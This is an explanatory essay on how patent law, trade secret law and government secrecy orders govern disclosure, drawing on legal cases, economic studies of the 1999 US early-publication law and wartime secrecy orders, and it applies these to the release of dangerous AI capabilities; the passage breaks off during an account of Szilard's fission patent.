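# Patents, Trade Secrets and the Disclosure of Dangerous AI Capabilities

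## How patents and trade secrets govern disclosure, and what changes when knowledge is dangerous

Patents and trade secrets are the two main ways the law lets an inventor profit from knowledge that others could easily copy. A patent gives the inventor a temporary exclusive right, and in exchange the inventor must publish how the invention works. Trade secret law doesn't require publication, and protects valuable information against theft for as long as the owner keeps it secret. Society gains when knowledge spreads, but few people will pay to produce knowledge that everyone else gets for free. Economists have studied patents and trade secrets for decades, mostly with this problem in mind.

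Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, but some of what they learn could help people do harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computers or a criminal break into them. *Dangerous diffusion* is the spread of a harmful capability to people able and willing to misuse it. Publishing an advance can speed up or slow down this spread, depending on who learns what and how long the advance would otherwise have stayed secret.

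### The patent bargain

Lawyers call a patent a bargain in which the inventor describes the invention in public and the state forbids everyone else to use it for a fixed term. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property treaty, requires members to make that term last at least twenty years from the filing date. Even a second inventor who arrives at the same result independently needs the patent holder's permission to use it.

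American law, in the U.S. Code's *§ 112. Specification*, requires a patent to describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable a person skilled in the field to make and use it. That person may have to experiment a little. The examiners' manual of the USPTO, the American patent office, still uses the Supreme Court's 1916 test of whether the experimentation is undue or unreasonable.

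In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court read this duty strictly, holding that an inventor who claims a whole class of things must teach the reader to make the whole class. Amgen, a drug company, held patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. It had disclosed the exact sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job, and its rival Sanofi said the others could number in the millions. For those, Amgen offered two general methods. The Court unanimously rejected the claims, calling the methods "research assignments".

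This strict disclosure requirement protects the public from granting an exclusive right for knowledge it never receives, but it puts the public at risk when the invention is harmful. A valid patent on a method of breaking into a power station's control system would contain instructions that a competent stranger could follow, and the exclusive right granted in exchange would restrain only people who fear a lawsuit.

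Publicity can also help protect people from dangerous technology. In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Sprankling describes the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty's attempt to patent a genetically engineered micro-organism. The application drew wide attention, scientists argued in the litigation that genetic research might threaten the human race, and the Environmental Protection Agency later adopted rules for such organisms. Sprankling doubts that officials would get a similar warning about a hazardous AI system. He argues that its core algorithms are unpatentable abstract ideas, so their owners keep them as trade secrets.

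### What trade secret law protects against

A trade secret needs no application and has no expiry date. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out. The law forbids acquiring the information by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of confidence. It expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a product to the process that made it.

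Trade secret law can stop former employees from using a company's secrets at a competitor, but it doesn't stop a competitor from working out the same processes independently. By 1966 Harshaw Chemical had spent seventeen years and more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation, which no one else had done. Several of its employees left and formed or joined Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969 that had grown its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Harshaw's protection under state law and reinstated an order that barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw had claimed.

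Chief Justice Burger compared a patent to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve. He saw only a remote possibility that anyone with a clearly patentable invention would rely on trade secret law instead. Justice Marshall agreed with the outcome but not with that prediction, because a trade secret, unlike a patent, can last forever, and firms do weigh the two options.

The gaps in trade secret protection matter more for dangerous knowledge than they did for crystals. A court can award Harshaw money or stop Bicron's production, but it cannot make a criminal group forget a stolen method, and trade secret law does not stop a stranger from independently discovering the method and posting it online. AI may also make secrets easier to discover. Sprankling expects courts to start asking whether an AI system, rather than a person, could readily find the information. Information that once took hundreds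 of hours to piece together would then lose its legal protection, after already becoming easier to discover in practice.

### The disclosure paradox

Even an owner who wants to share a secret with the right people for a fair price faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has it without having paid.

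Suppose a small company has found a way to halve the cost of training an AI model and offers it to a large developer for $10 million. The developer asks what the method is. If the company refuses to say, the developer cannot tell whether the method works or whether its own engineers already use it. If the company explains, the developer can use the method without paying. Arrow thought that a buyer might instead base its bid on the average value of similar offers in the past. If one in ten had proved genuine, the developer might bid $1 million, and a seller with a genuine method would refuse.

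Patent law and trade secret law ease this problem in different ways. A patent holder can explain everything to a buyer because the holder can still sell the right to use the method afterward. The owner of a trade secret can ask the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The Court reasoned in *Kewanee* that without enforceable promises of that kind, owners would hoard what they know.

Suppose instead that the company has discovered a way to break the encryption that a bank uses. The bank would want the information, but a convincing demonstration would hand over a working attack, perhaps to an employee who would resell it. A patent would be worse because it would publish the attack. A confidentiality agreement helps as far as the company can trust the people who sign it, and Arrow had already noticed that employees take information with them when they change jobs and that using information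 tends to reveal it.

### When spillovers become a cost

Economists usually welcome the leaks of knowledge that worry sellers. They use the term *spillover* for the benefit people get from knowledge they did not pay to produce. Passing on an existing idea costs almost nothing, so Arrow concluded that the efficient price of a discovery, once made, is zero. But it is hard to get anyone to make discoveries at that price.

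Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, estimated the size of these benefits using American company data from 1980 to 2015. Research by one firm can raise the productivity of others that work on similar technology, but it can also take customers from firms that sell similar products, an effect called "business stealing". To tell the two effects apart, they measured how similar pairs of firms were in their patents and, separately, in their sales. The gains from shared technology were much larger than the losses from business stealing. An extra dollar of research earned about 14% for the firm that spent it and about 58% for society.

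That fourfold gap is a standard argument for subsidising research and letting its results spread. But the estimate is based on listed companies' market value, patents, productivity and own research. The data don't cover ransomware gangs, and they include victims' losses only if those show up in some company's accounts. When attackers can also use the research, the total return includes harms that the estimate was not designed to measure, and for some kinds of knowledge those harms could outweigh the benefits.

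In ordinary accounts of disclosure, a competitor who learns from a firm's research is a beneficiary. When the research involves a dangerous capability, the competitor may also become a second source of it, by guarding it less carefully or by releasing an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of AI release decisions, lists competitors' releases among the ways an attacker can replace something that its developer withheld, alongside theft, leaks and *distillation*, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another.

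Whether disclosing dangerous knowledge does more good than harm depends on the *offence-defence balance*, the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, so research intended to protect people could leave them worse off.

### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders

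*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest account of the factors. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find, at least after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether those arguments also apply to AI research.

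They begin with how much publication adds to an attacker's abilities. It adds little for someone who would have discovered the method independently or heard of it from another attacker. It also adds little for someone who cannot follow the paper, or who lacks the equipment and know-how that the paper leaves out. The people who gain most are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range the two call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone extends to more skilled people when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and to less skilled people when the publication includes a ready-made attack that needs no skill to run.

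Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" presents Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for them. After the detector screened out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

The same questions about prior knowledge and the ability to use it apply to defenders, along with three others: how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. These factors all favor defenders in software, where programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. They are unfavorable for door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and by his own account the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system in each building.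 They are least favorable in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered much AI research closer to research on locks than to research on software. AI imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are hard to patch. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, but recognising colleagues by voice is too useful to give up. They tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases.

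Shevlane and Dafoe argue from examples and don't measure how much misuse any publication caused. Their examples also date from a time when the worry was fake text and fake voices. AI systems now find and exploit software flaws, so much of the dangerous knowledge is again about problems that can be patched. By their criteria, this should favour openness, provided that somebody writes the patch and users install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The benefit of disclosure is disputed even for ordinary software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, cites work by Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software.

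Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Two master's students made a similar argument in 2019 when they replicated GPT-2 and released the result to show that withholding it was futile. If every laboratory reasons this way, they will all publish, and the prediction will be self-fulfilling. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Rebuilding a model from a paper that describes it, which many groups can do, is also different from having the idea in the first place.

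### Four layers of disclosure

A developer can choose separately whether to disclose each of four things: that a result exists, how good it is, how the developer achieved it, and the working artefact itself. The table applies these *layers of disclosure* to an AI system that has found a way to break into a widely used program.

| Layer | What the developer would reveal | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
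| Existence | The system can break into this program | Other searchers, who learn that success is possible, and defenders, who learn that they should look |
| Quality | How often the attack succeeds and what it costs | Anyone deciding how much effort to put into defence, or into attack |
| Method | The flaw and the way the system found it | Skilled people who could not have found it alone |
| Artefact | The attack code, or the AI model | People with little skill, or without the money to train such a model |

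The last column follows Shevlane and Dafoe, who point out that each part of a publication has its own Goldilocks zone. A scientific insight matters most to capable researchers who had nearly reached it themselves, while code matters most to less capable groups, because stronger ones could write it themselves after reading the paper.

Patent law requires applicants to disclose the method, whether or not they release the artefact. Trade secret law lets owners publicise a result while keeping the method secret, and AI researchers have begun to do the same deliberately. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study that tested AI on software flaws not yet public, released anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses. It withheld the targets, the exploit instructions and even the patches, since a patch points to the flaw it fixes. The paper acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot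 fully rerun the experiments.

Different layers can also go to different audiences. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the broad findings of risk models widely while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted several tiers, with the level of detail depending on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. A cryptographic proof can also show that a result is correct without revealing anything about the method. Company policy has not kept up with these options. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, the safety frameworks of the leading AI laboratories mostly address whether to deploy a model, and give much less guidance on how to release one that is cleared for deployment but could still do harm.

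### How long a secret lasts

A developer who withholds a dangerous method usually does so to allow time for a defence. The *secrecy period* runs from when the developer obtains a result until someone else obtains it through discovery, copying, theft or a leak. A simple formula shows what determines its length.

Suppose that n other teams are searching for the result, that each finds it at an average rate of r a year, and that leaks of every kind occur at a rate of m a year. Suppose also that these events are independent and that the rates never change. The chance that one team has still found nothing after t years is then exp(−rt). Multiplying the chances for all n teams and for the leaks gives exp(−(nr + m)t), the chance that the secret is still intact. Two results follow:

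- mean secrecy period = 1/(nr + m) years
- chance that the secret outlasts a defence needing D years = exp(−(nr + m)D)

If five teams each have a success rate of 0.2 a year (one success in five years of searching, on average) and the leak rate is also 0.2 a year, the total rate is 1.2 a year and the mean secrecy period is 10 months. A defence that takes six months, such as a difficult software patch, has a 55% chance of being ready before secrecy ends, while one that takes three years, such as replacing equipment, has a 3% chance.

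Better security helps less when many other teams are searching. In this example, stopping every leak would lengthen the mean time only from 10 months to 12, because the five teams would keep searching. With a single rival team, it would double the mean from 30 months to 60.

An announcement can shorten the period even if it reveals nothing about the method. The Court in *Kewanee* recognised in 1974 that competitors who learn a problem has a solution may make an extra effort to find it. If the announcement doubles the number of searching teams to ten, the mean period falls to about 5.5 months, and the six-month defence has a 33% chance of being ready in time. The announcement might also spur the defenders, but to break even it would have to cut the time they need from six months to about 3.3.

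These rates are invented, and the formula oversimplifies. The chances may be neither constant nor independent, because a new generation of AI models could make the discovery easier for every team at once. The formula also treats all finders alike, but if a university group makes the discovery and keeps quiet, the secrecy period ends without any dangerous diffusion.

Commey deals with that last problem by applying the same exponential form to attackers and defenders separately. His baseline also assumes that sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. After a year of withholding, these attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model at the start would have raised the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50, so withholding delays the defenders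 more. Commey still does not conclude that release is the better policy, because opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

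## The US law of 1999 that made patent applications public early

The delays in Commey's model are assumptions. Measuring the effect of earlier publication requires a case in which the publication date changed but the inventions stayed the same. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 comes close, because it brought forward the publication of most American patent applications by about two years. Economists have used it to estimate how fast published knowledge spreads, who uses it and how much duplicated research it prevents.

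### What the Act changed

Before the Act, the USPTO published an application only when it granted the patent, and in 2000 granting one took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew, so an inventor who failed to get a patent could keep the invention as a trade secret. For applications filed on or after 29 November 2000, the office by default publishes 18 months after filing, even if it has not reached a decision. This changed the patent bargain, because most inventors must now reveal the invention before they know whether they will get an exclusive right.

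Congress softened the change in two ways. An inventor who gives up patent protection abroad can still keep the application secret until grant. And an inventor who gets the patent can claim reasonable royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, if the claims stayed substantially the same.

Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, arguing that it would stifle the flow of new inventions. Most applicants accepted it, and only 8.6% of successful applications from the first three years used the opt-out, according to *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022). A few firms hurried to file under the old rules. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) reports that Nintendo filed 29 applications on the last day before the change, out of 33 in the two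 surrounding months.

### More follow-on work, and sooner

A patent cites earlier patents that bear on it, so economists use citations as a rough record of who built on what. Simply comparing citations before and after the Act would mix its effects with those of the dot-com crash. Hegde and colleagues therefore matched 316,563 American patents with "twin" applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. That office had published at 18 months since its founding in 1977, so the Act left its timetable alone. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

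- effect of the Act = (change in citations to the American patents) − (change in citations to their European twins)

The subtraction removes whatever affects both twins, such as the quality of the invention or the state of the economy. Relative to their twins, the American patents received 14.7% more citations over the ten years from publication and 5.7% more over five years. Over three years their citations fell, perhaps because publication used to coincide with the grant, which also attracts attention. The time from application to first citation shortened by about a quarter. Part of this is nearly automatic, since nobody can build on a document before it appears, but that part still matters to someone worried about diffusion.

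The Act affected even inventions that Europe was already publishing. Hegde and colleagues argue that this is because American inventors search American records first, and they tested the idea with Japanese twins, which the Japanese office publishes in Japanese. In a version of the analysis that allowed for national trends, the time to the first citation fell by 37% relative to Japanese twins and by 20% relative to European ones. The Act made little difference to inventions filed under an international treaty that puts them all in one searchable collection. Public information can therefore still reach few of the people who could use it. Someone who translates a dangerous method, or moves it from an obscure archive to a popular one, may spread it even though it was never secret.

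Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, based their main estimate on 160,232 inventions filed within a year of the changeover, rather than on twins, and looked for a sudden jump in citations at the changeover date. Publishing one year earlier raised citations by 11% to 19%, depending on when the count began. The increase was about as large among inventors abroad (9.8%) as among those in the United States (8.1%). It was about twice as large for patents handled by outside law firms (12.1%) as for the rest (5.7%), which suggests that early publication helps most where someone searches systematically.

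Hegde and colleagues also found that listed companies whose fields had longer publication delays before the Act, and so gained more from it, raised their research spending. A company with one standard deviation more exposure, or about 16 months of earlier publication, spent 4% more. They compare this increase to the effect of raising the US research tax credit by 6 to 16 percentage points.

Early publication also eased the disclosure paradox for sellers, because buyers could now read a standard official document before negotiating. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, studied biomedical licences, contracts in which one company pays to use another's invention. After the Act, companies signed these licences about 10 months sooner on average, often shortly after publication at 18 months.

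### How far the knowledge spread

The two main studies appear to disagree about whether publication carries knowledge into unexpected fields, a question that matters a great deal when the knowledge is dangerous. Hegde and colleagues described each patent by the share of its classification codes in each of 7,154 technology groups. They then measured the overlap between a patent and later ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the patents have no group in common. For example, a patent split equally between batteries and sensors has a similarity of 0.71 to a patent on batteries alone.

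For each patent, they ranked later patents from least to most similar to it. After the Act, similarity rose by 12% at the middle of the ranking and by 3.4% three-quarters of the way up. They took this to mean that inventors were drawing on work related to their own but not directly competing with it. Baruffaldi and Simeth found that citations rose by 9% among patents that shared nearly all their technology codes with the original, but did not rise significantly among those that shared few or none.

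The results disagree less than they appear to, because Hegde and colleagues compared patents only within the same technology subclass, so even their "distant" patents are closely related. Together, the results suggest that early publication spreads ideas into adjacent work that the inventor may not have had in mind. They give little reason to expect that early publication alone will carry a method into a remote field.

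### Less duplicated research

Congress wanted the Act to stop inventors from unknowingly repeating one another's work. The theoretical model in *Patent Publication and Innovation* shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that developing an idea into a patent costs c, and that with probability d somebody else has already applied for the same thing. Under the old rules, the inventor spent c and found out afterwards. Under the new rules, the inventor can find out first and spend nothing if the idea is taken:

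- expected saving per idea = d × c

With a one-in-ten chance of a duplicate and a development cost of $2 million, early publication saves $200,000 on average.

Lück and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They counted how often patent examiners cited a particular earlier patent when rejecting a later claim as old or obvious. They compared patents filed just before and just after the change, then American patents with European patents on the same inventions, then inventions filed only in the United States with those also filed abroad. Across the three methods, patents published early blocked 2.9% to 14.3% fewer later claims. They found no such fall when they matched patents whose owners had opted out of early publication with similar older patents, which is what one would expect if publication was the cause.

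Hegde and colleagues found signs of the same thing. Overlap among the most similar patents fell by 2.1%, although a measure based on the patents' wording didn't show the drop. Inventors also abandoned up to 5.2% fewer applications than would be expected from the earlier trend. This figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, because the twin sample contains only American applications that were granted.

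The amount of research saved is harder to estimate. An inventor who reads a rival's application might drop the project, or might finish it and not claim the part that overlaps. Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending. They estimate that if only paperwork changed, the law still saved millions of hours of professional time over nine years. If companies redirected the duplicated research itself, the saving could reach billions of dollars a year, though they think the true figure is surely lower.

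### Whether patents teach anything

These results would surprise many legal scholars. Roin's *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)* (2005), as quoted by Hegde and colleagues, concluded that patent disclosures play "an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers". Ouellette's *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* cites several others who doubt that disclosure can justify the patent system.

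Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, objects to the legalese and vague language of the average patent. Seymore (2019), in *Patenting the Unexplained*, points out that inventors need not understand why an invention works, so a patent may not explain the underlying principle. Burk, in *Patent Silences*, reviews a "surprising number" of doctrines that allow or encourage applicants to say nothing about parts of their inventions. Companies also have a reason not to read patents at all, since a company that knowingly infringes one is in a worse legal position than a company that never saw it.

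Studies of the Act found that earlier publication had effects, which rules out the extreme view that patents teach nothing and nobody reads them. The studies don't show that readers learned the methods, though. Lawyers and examiners, rather than inventors, choose many patent citations, and a rival who learns only that somebody has claimed an idea has reason enough to avoid it. In terms of the layers of disclosure, much of the effect could come from revealing that a result exists rather than from revealing the method.

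Two findings by Baruffaldi and Simeth suggest that the technical content mattered too. Their results held when they counted only the citations that applicants supplied. The increase was also larger in technologies where one patent tends to describe a whole invention (15%) than in those where the description is spread across many patents (9.3%). If early publication had only alerted people that somebody had claimed an idea, the increase should have depended less on how complete the description was.

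### Firms that turned to secrecy

All these estimates are based on inventions that somebody chose to patent. Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, examined whether the Act changed that choice. They studied listed American companies from 1996 to 2005 and measured reliance on secrecy by how often a company's annual report mentioned trade secrets relative to patents. They compared industries where the patent office had been slow to process applications, and where the Act therefore made the most difference, with industries where it had been quick.

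On average, neither patenting nor secrecy changed significantly, but industries responded in opposite ways. Boot and Vladimirov sorted industries into thirds by the stock market value of their recent patents, as a sign of how promising their research was. Companies in the top third patented more and relied less on secrecy, while those in the middle third patented less and relied more on secrecy. In the middle third, patenting fell by about 2% in an industry with 10% longer delays before the Act.

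Their explanation is that published applications let rivals see each other's work and avoid competing directly over existing products. This makes existing products more profitable, so companies become quicker to abandon risky projects that would replace them. Staff who expect a project to be abandoned don't work hard on it. A company with moderately good prospects therefore has a reason to keep its work secret, to commit itself to the risky project.

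The secrecy measure is indirect. It rose in the middle third mainly because companies mentioned patents less, not because they mentioned secrets more. All the companies were large enough to be listed on a stock exchange, and start-ups may behave differently.

Boot and Vladimirov also found that patents from the more affected industries became less cited and less disruptive. This finding and the rise in citations that Hegde and colleagues measured can both be true, because the twin comparison measures how much more attention the same invention gets when the office publishes it early, whereas Boot and Vladimirov study which inventions companies send to the office in the first place. If a government forced AI developers to publish sooner, what they published could be used more widely, but they could also move more of their work outside the rule's scope.

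### What carries over to dangerous knowledge

Early publication of a dangerous method would probably speed up follow-on work, first among people in neighbouring fields who search systematically. Many of them would fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, able to apply the method but not to discover it. Some would be defenders. The Act also raised citations somewhat more in fields where more inventors had opted for secrecy, so early publication may have the most effect where inventors would otherwise have kept their methods secret.

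One drawback of secrecy is that teams that can't see each other's results keep searching for the same thing, which shortens the time a result stays secret. The estimates from the Act suggest that this drawback is real but moderate. Early publication removed at most about a seventh of the blocked claims, so most of the overlap continued even when inventors could read each other's applications.

Publication would also reduce duplicated work among criminals. A company that finds its idea in a rival's application has reason to work on something else, but a criminal would use the published result. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Hegde and his co-authors recall that Thomas Edison tried two thousand filament materials before finding one that worked in a light bulb. Readers of his patent did not have to repeat that search, and attackers who read about a published attack would not have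 to rediscover it.

None of these studies measured misuse. Patent citations capture follow-on work by people who apply for patents, and an attacker has no reason to apply for one. A patent also reveals less than code or model weights do, so releasing code or weights would likely have larger effects than the studies measured for published descriptions.

The Act also mostly affected the timing of publication. About three-quarters of the applications filed in the years just before it led to patents, which the office already published when it granted them. The studies therefore can't show what happens when a government withholds inventions altogether, as the United States did with secrecy orders during the Second World War.

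## American secrecy orders and atomic secrecy, from 1939

Congress passed the wartime secrecy law on 1 July 1940, just after the fall of France and seventeen months before the United States entered the war. The law let the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". By 1945 the office had issued about 11,200 of these *secrecy orders*, or one for roughly every 25 applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the records of wartime agencies to identify 8,475 of the affected applications and trace what happened to the firms and the technology. A group of physicists had begun their own effort in 1939, without legal backing, to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany.

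### How officials chose what to keep secret

The chief examiner in each of the Patent Office's 65 examining divisions made the first selection, forwarding any application that seemed to bear on national defence. Reviewers then read it on behalf of the armed services, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the government's research contracts. One reviewer from the War Production Board said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war and whether the information could help the enemy.

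The procedure favoured secrecy. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but the office would lift it only if all four agencies agreed, and this took two to six months. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 they risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if they disclosed the invention. Inventors could offer the invention to the government and claim payment for its use if they later received a patent.

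Even so, the reviewers recommended secrecy for only a minority of the applications they saw, about 25% in 1941 and about 40% in 1945. In some fields, secrecy orders covered a large share of the patents filed between 1939 and 1945, including 45% in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

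Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Secret patents later received about 2.5 more citations than unreviewed patents of the same class and year, while the average patent received 4.6. He instead compared heavily affected firms with lightly affected ones, and patents kept secret for years with those kept secret for months. He left out the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, because its patents stayed secret after the mass cancellation.

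### Firms that left the restricted fields

For each firm and field of technology, Gross calculated the share of wartime applications that received a secrecy order. He then checked whether the firm applied for any patent in that field in each five-year period before and after the war. The table shows how much less likely a firm was to patent in a field if all of its wartime applications there had received secrecy orders, rather than almost none. The figures are percentage-point changes since 1930–34.

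| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Firms without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |

Firms with a research contract showed no significant change. The government was their customer, and officials could permit them to show a secret invention to military suppliers. A small firm without a contract often had nobody to sell to. Some firms stopped patenting altogether. A firm whose applications had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent anything in 1946–50, and 36 points less likely in 1951–55.

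These effects lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after most of the orders had ended. Gross suggests that a firm that has moved staff and equipment into a new field cannot cheaply move them back. The peacetime secrecy law of the early 1950s may also have kept firms wary.

Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks the change was mostly in research. If firms had switched to trade secrets, he would expect large firms to have reacted most, but they reacted least.

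### Lost sales and missing inventions

Secrecy orders also kept products off the market. Gross tested this with the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the firm with the most secrecy orders. He listed 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and searched for them in five editions of the catalogue. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Other companies may have sold products that did the same job, so the loss to customers could have been smaller than the loss to the inventors.

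To measure follow-on invention, Gross used the fact that the orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one from early 1945 spent less than one. Orders delayed patents on applications filed in 1940 by two and a half years on average, and had no measurable effect on the timing of those filed in 1945. He compared the secret patents from each year with ordinary patents of the same class and year, then compared those differences across years.

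Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely to ever be cited than those filed in 1940, relative to ordinary patents. That is a large difference, given that 86% of patents in the sample were cited at least once. Counting all citations, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many. Secrecy had no detectable effect on the patents of contractors, who could sometimes share their work.

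Two checks suggest that differences in quality do not explain this pattern. First, the length of secrecy made no difference to how often firms cited their own patents, as one would expect if missing information caused the pattern, since a firm knows its own secrets. Second, the pattern was also absent among patents that officials had reviewed and left public. However, the data omit the earliest follow-on work because the patent office only began printing citations in 1947.

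Most of the loss was in patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors cited long-secret patents about as often as the others, so the orders seem to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

### Whether the orders hid the technology

Gross also tested whether the orders did what Congress wanted. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and counted how often they appeared in the text of other patents and in books that Google has scanned. Gross gives "radar" and "fission" as examples. Before 1945, the use of words from secret patents rose no faster than the use of other new words. It jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least a decade.

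This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that secrecy orders were the reason. The military was classifying its own research in the same years, scientific journals were holding back papers, and the end of the war gave people new reasons to write about radar. An enemy could also learn from sources other than print. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a British radar set from a bomber that had come down near Rotterdam and learned how its most advanced component worked by taking it apart.

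### The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951

In August 1945, several officials at a meeting to plan the end of the wartime orders feared that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. Congress nevertheless created one in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law in February 1952 and is still in force. Its current text in the U.S. Code, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, covers private inventions as well as those in which the government has an interest. If a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must impose a secrecy order. Each order lasts a year in peacetime, and the office must renew it if the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. Inventors can now appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the penalties are the same as in 1941.

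The Act also lets inventors claim compensation on broader grounds. The Department of Defense explained in 1951 that earlier bills would have covered only the government's use of an invention, while the new one would also cover damage caused by the secrecy order. Under the U.S. Code, an inventor whose application is otherwise ready for approval can claim compensation from the agency that requested the order. If they cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

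In *Constant v. United States* (1980), Judge Davis held that inventors can recover even if the secrecy order did not delay their patent, as long as they prove actual damage. Damage is hard to prove, for much the same reason as in Arrow's disclosure paradox. A buyer's offer would be the best evidence of the invention's value, but a strict order forbids the inventor to show the invention to buyers. The Federation of American Scientists' online archive *Invention Secrecy* records that Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two inventors who sued the Air Force, settled for $63,000 in 2015.

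At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had imposed 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, almost three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. Over five years it imposed 674 and rescinded 81. Agencies renew most orders year after year, as the Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted, so an order nominally for one year can last for decades. Orders vary in severity, and 145 of the new ones were of the type that mainly restricts exports. A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the system as still operating.

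Peacetime secrecy orders are rare. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office imposed them on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. Most seem to concern military technology, though in the 1970s some covered the work of cryptographers outside government. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has not released its current criteria for imposing the orders, so outsiders can't tell how broadly they apply. In 2012 the patent office asked whether it should extend them to economically important inventions. Industry groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system.

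The Act has a large gap, because the office can review an invention only if somebody applies for a patent, so it never reviews a dangerous method that a company keeps as a trade secret. A secrecy order, like trade secret law, also does not stop someone who never files from discovering the same invention independently.

### The physicists' attempt to stop publishing

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy. News of its discovery in Germany reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living there, saw that if each split released neutrons, they could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He had patented the idea of a chain reaction in Britain in the 1930s and assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 he had written to withdraw the patent, but after hearing about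 fission he sent a telegram to reinstate it.

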